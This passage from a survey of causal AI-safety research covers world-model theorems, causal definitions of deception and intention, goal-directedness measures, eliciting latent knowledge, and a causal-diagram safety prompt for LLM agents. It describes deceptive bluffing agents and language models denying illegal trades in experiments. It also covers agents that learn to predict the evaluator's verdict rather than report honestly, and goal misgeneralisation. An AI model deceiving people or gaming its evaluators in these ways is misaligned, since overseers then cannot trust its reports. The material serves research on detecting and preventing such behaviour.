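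A coauthor replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, because an agent that can adapt without being told the shift could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information. The theorem therefore applies to that agent too. This is correct, but it doesn't show that such agents exist. In the guessing task, an agent that observes nothing and doesn't know q has to guess the same way at every q, so it can't keep its regret low on both sides of the switch. The theorem covers an uninformed agent only if the agent's observations reveal enough about the shift.

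The second objection was that "world model" suggests something inside the agent, whereas the theorem is about behaviour. You could question an agent about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. Each set of questions would produce a different causal graph, and neither graph has to match anything the agent uses to make decisions. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent bets without assuming that the person calculates with it. Dalcy preferred to say that the method finds the causal beliefs implied by an agent's behaviour about whatever variables the questioner chooses.

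Dalcy also worked through the proof and concluded that the theorem for imperfect agents needs conditions that the paper leaves implicit. One is that, as q rises, an imperfect agent switches decisions in the same orderly way as an optimal one, only slightly early or late. The regret bound alone would let it switch back and forth.

### Agents that affect their environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), who work at Oregon State University, outside the working group, proved that an adaptable agent must have learned a causal model even if its actions affect its environment, as when an industrial robot moves around a plant and transforms products. Their paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, was published at the NeurIPS conference and removed the original theorem's main restriction on the task. Richens and Everitt had expected the result to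 hold without that restriction, because it mainly simplified their proofs. Removing it matters for the wider programme because the original theorem left out agents such as a recommender that shifts its users' opinions.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also identified conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. Their method still relies on an optimal policy oracle that receives the shift as an input, so it does not address Dalcy's first objection.

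### Agents with many goals

The working group's next result concerned agents that face new goals rather than new environments. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", and a goal's depth is the number of steps it contains. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

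Their method again looks for a switch. You offer the agent a choice between two goals: to try an action 100 times and have it work at most k times, or to try it 100 times and have it work more than k times. The agent commits itself with its first move. If the action works 80% of the time, a competent agent will change its choice at around k = 80. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

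|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same error bound at depth 901. Even unreliable agents must therefore encode an accurate model if they can pursue long enough sequences of goals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the first agent's error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong about rare accidents, which are often what safety engineers most want to predict.

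Myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the transition probabilities can be learned from such an agent's policy, even an optimal one. An agent needs a world model only when it has to plan over several steps.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that the method can work even when an agent's abilities are uneven, at least in small environments.

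The 2025 theorem recovers less than the 2024 one. If two features of the world change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone might intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They also acknowledge that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Dalcy's second objection therefore applies here too.

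An agent with a single goal may need to know very little about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy for one reward function reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal provides n log m bits of information. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 probabilities. An agent's need for a detailed model depends much more on the range of things it can do than on how well it does any one of them.

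### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Harwood and colleagues at Dovetail Research, who are outside the working group, credit it by name for the two world-model papers. Other outside researchers have extended the results to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state of the world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), also from Dovetail, extended the 2025 theorem to randomised agents and partially observed environments. For randomised agents, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals always achieves at least half the best success rate, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

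The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can act at random and do as well as it would under any other policy. It needs to know only which of the two goals is more likely to be achieved. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it may fail if delay is penalised. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding how agents cope with missing information in practice.

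*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) gets further by asking agents to bet on their future observations. The result assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average, not on every goal. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but clearly favour opposite bets. An agent whose memory treats them alike will do badly on at least one of the bets, so an agent with low regret needs a memory that distinguishes them.

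Nayebi also proved that knowing these transition probabilities, even exactly, does not in general settle counterfactual questions. For example, questioning a capable agent in this way would not tell you which of the two models of Mr Jones's lawn was right. This limits the use of recovered models for applying the working group's definitions, because response incentives and instrumental control incentives both depend on counterfactuals.

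*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) addresses Dalcy's first objection directly. Its agents receive no information about the shift and have to infer it from experience. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech, proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory in that state must differ between them. They also showed that if the memory contains enough information to predict how well actions would serve a rich set of test goals, someone could decode an approximate model of the local environment from it.

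An experiment with a corridor that ends in a fork illustrates this. In half the trials, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from choosing an arm at random, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When an agent first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier applied to its internal state could not predict whether the controls were swapped. Once an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

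This partly answers Dalcy's second objection, because it concerns what the agent's memory contains and not only what its choices imply. But the decoding theorem assumes that the memory is good enough to evaluate the test goals, and an outsider may be able to decode information that the agent doesn't consult as a model. It remains unproved that capable agents must contain a distinct world model that they use for planning.

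Designers can also build a causal model into an agent from the start. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that tracks both the state of the world and which shift may have occurred. The paper proves that a standard planning method for partly hidden environments can still work when the shift is unknown.

### Predicting an agent from its record

Safety testers see how a system behaves in testing and want to know what it will do after deployment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far testers can predict this if the agent chooses whatever its internal model predicts will be best. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where testers observed it. They call its behaviour weakly predictable after the environment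 changes if testers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, 40% of patients have good blood pressure, and A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the existing data. In one, A would work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, while in the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

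Prediction is easier if the new conditions were already common. Suppose that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure. Suppose also that the patients in this group for whom B worked made up 80% of all patients, and those for whom A worked made up 30%. Even if the drug made A work for everyone in the remaining 10%, A would work for only 40% of patients, so the AI will not choose it. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when testers can rule out a decision in this way. Testers can check the condition using behavioural data alone.

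They also proved that testers can't determine from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which shows that a causal model can be recovered from an agent's policies across a vast range of shifts, because testers here see only one environment. But the result shows that extracting a full model from an agent is difficult in practice, because testers need to know how the agent would respond to many new conditions, which is much of what they wanted to learn from the model.

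## Deception, goals and honesty in language models, 2023 to 2026

The sequence left open how to tell what an AI system believes and intends. From 2023, members of the working group and their coauthors defined deception, intention, goal-directedness and honesty in causal terms, and tried to make most of the definitions testable on real systems. They were especially interested in language models.

### A bluff in a war game

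Philosophers often define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that you do not hold yourself. Ward, Everitt and two coauthors turned this into a definition for causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (NeurIPS 2023). Their definition refers only to how agents behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund illustrate it with a war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

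A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The opponent attacks anyone who retreats but never attacks a defender, because nine defenders in ten are strong. A weak signaller therefore always defends, since it gets 2 points for defending and only 1 for retreating.

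A weak signaller that defends is deceiving the opponent, because it meets three conditions:

- **The opponent has a false belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. The opponent holds off, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the truth.
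- **The signaller intends the opponent to hold off.** If the opponent were certain to hold off anyway, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would stop bluffing.
- **The signaller does not share the belief.** This is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The signaller defends whatever its strength, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength at all.

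Sahbane and colleagues then tried to train agents not to deceive. In the war game, the signaller became honest when trained with a path-specific objective, which gave it no credit for influencing its opponent. In another game, an adviser could score only by influencing someone else, so the same method left it with no reward to learn from. Agents trained with a "shield", which rejected any new policy it found deceptive, learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield has to check every possible state of the game and start from a policy already known to be safe, which is much harder outside toy problems.

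### The reasons an agent acts

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues developed the account of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with some other action, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed. Destroying the car is a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

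More formally, suppose the agent follows policy π when it could have followed π̂. It intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π],

and no smaller set would do. The last clause deals with people who have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter. The full definition also restricts Y to the situations in which the agent's choice made the difference.

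Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The same condition is the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive, so researchers can use the group's earlier theory to rule out some intentions before training a system.

Testers rarely know a system's beliefs or utility, so the paper also gives a behavioural version, in which testers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

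Ward and colleagues applied this test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. These were single conversations with a long-superseded model, and they are useful mainly as illustrations of the method.

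A tester who guarantees an outcome by telling a language model about it may also change what the model believes or tries to do. In one of these tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may instead have inferred from the extra sentence what the instructions were for, or given more weight to avoiding harm because of it.

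*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem. Whether a model's falsehood is strategic depends on what the model believes, but its beliefs change easily with context, and it may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit. Ward and colleagues' definition correctly does not count this as deception, because the coins would fall the same way whatever outcome were guaranteed.

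Shkolnikov suggests comparing profitable lies with unprofitable ones. A model that has made an illegal trade can keep its profit by denying the trade, but a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model favours only the profitable lie, the profit is probably part of the reason. In experiments on two families of openly available models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the supposed mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for misleading them. This supports the group's general approach of changing a possible reason for a behaviour and observing the effect, though this is hard to do cleanly.

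### Scoring goal-directedness

The test in *Discovering Agents* showed only whether a system was an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduced a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

For a policy π and a candidate utility function U,

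MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions D, and n is the number of options at each. The policies π* represent agents that pursue U with every possible level of skill and are otherwise as random as they can be. You choose whichever of them best predicts the real system.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse's score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

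If the goal is unknown, you can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one, so you need not look far into the future.

The measure was tested only in a 4-by-10 gridworld with a cliff and an upward wind. Scores fell as the agent took more random actions. They also fell when the target area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

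Applying MEG to a chatbot is harder. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. You can also miss a goal if you measure the wrong variables. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, and warn that a low score does not show that the system has no goals.

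### Building towers in 2025

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question, which was whether a model uses the abilities it has when someone gives it a goal. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

For example, suppose random two-block towers average 15 cm, and a model could average 17 cm given how accurately it can measure blocks. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are, on average, as tall as its measuring accuracy allows.

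The tasks used three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task added building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined the other three. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the component skills separately, then simulated how well the model would do if it used them fully.

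They tested three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic, running each model 30 times on every task and component skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not.

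Context length did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. The score also differed from raw performance. GPT-4o, for example, built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

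All eight models have since been superseded, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The evaluation also covers only goals stated in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity instead. Many safety concerns are about unstated goals, which this method does not measure.

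### Is there a goal to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, mainly because the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. They also point out that if two mice each try to anticipate the other, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

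Some of their examples are weaker. They note that if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. But MEG gives the mouse a score of zero when both directions are worth the same to it, which seems right. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against methods that read a network's activity as it runs.

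The objection about competing goals is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of it by warning that the score depends on which variables you choose. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. They also think that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could remove some of the odd cases. The two sides disagree more about what the score means than about whether to calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

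### The weather reporter

An AI system may know things that the people checking its answers do not. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of training it to report those things honestly, known as eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Everitt and Richens, formalises the problem with causal influence diagrams.

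Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check its answers about those. The AI may also be able to infer the amount of sunshine from these readings, but the developers can't check that answer because nobody has measured the sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call in good faith is honest but not truthful. For a capable enough agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty, though not only honesty.

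To extend the example, suppose the evaluators call any warm, dry day sunny, and are right on every day used in training. An agent that gives its own best guess and an agent that predicts the evaluators' verdict will give the same answers and earn the same rewards in training. Now suppose that on a later warm, dry day, the AI can tell from the wind reading that it is cloudy. The honest agent will answer "cloudy", while the agent that predicts the verdict will answer "sunny". Friedl and colleagues make the same point about an AI that checks computer code, which is trained on an engineer's correct labels and then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

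They prove two results about agents that choose optimally:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that adapts optimally to all shifts will predict the evaluator instead of being honest.
- If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes in some other conditions, training may still produce the agent that predicts the evaluator. This assumes that the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

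The result about mistakes in training relies on the 2024 world-model theorem, so it has the same restrictions on the task. Both results assume that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables.

The result about perfect evaluators follows almost directly from its assumptions. If two agents behave identically in training and the method favours neither, training may produce the wrong one. The theorem therefore excludes a guarantee of honesty based on behaviour alone, however accurate the feedback in training. It does not establish how likely the wrong outcome is. Honesty might be easier to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator, in which case a real training method could usually produce an honest agent.

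It does not rule out methods that can tell the two agents apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability tools, which are used to examine the model's internals, but they do not offer a solution.

The paper also defines goal misgeneralisation, the subject of the post that the sequence never published. An agent misgeneralises if it performs optimally in training but, in new conditions, competently pursues a different goal and does very badly by the original one. In CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the end of the level in training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, so training does not determine which goal the agent will learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that misgeneralisation can happen whenever two such goals are indistinguishable in training and the training method is not biased towards either of the resulting agents.

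### Outside use and standing in the field

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before acting. The diagram includes utility nodes for both helpfulness and safety. The model receives the diagram as text, uses it to reason about the consequences of each action, and updates it as new information comes in.

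In one test, a user asked an agent to share their latest text message, which contained a verification code. An agent using an ordinary safety prompt noted the danger but shared the message. An agent with a diagram identified a privacy violation and asked for consent.

Hahm and colleagues tested four models on three sets of tasks. When GPT-4o controlled a simulated phone, the method raised its refusal rate on risky tasks to 80%, 54 percentage points higher than with an existing safety prompt. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 31% to 47%, but 42% of the attacks still succeeded. The gains were smaller on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests that models often refused already, and performance on its harmless tasks fell. Each action cost about three times as much.

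Much of the benefit on the phone came from updating the diagram. Without updates, GPT-4o refused only 37% of the risky tasks, because many dangers appeared only after it had started. The comparisons do not separate the effect of a causal diagram from the effect of making a model consider risks at every step. The software checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts but does not check whether its arrows are right, and the method does not use the working group's graphical tests for incentives. The results therefore show that the notation can be useful in a prompt, but they do not test the theory.

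In April 2025, Alexis Bellot of Google DeepMind, first author of the work on predicting agents from their behaviour, wrote that the case for causality research was under-stated in AI safety, with few convincing arguments in circulation. Bellot set out a dozen, including that causality research could help uncover what AI systems believe and predict what they will do in new conditions. Bellot belongs to this small research community and is not a neutral judge of how much attention it deserves, but the complaint suggests that the field had yet to persuade many others. Researchers outside the programme have extended its world-model theorems, used its diagrams and disputed its measure of goals, but Ward, MacDermott, Everitt and Richens remain the main contributors to its work on intention, goal-directedness and honesty.
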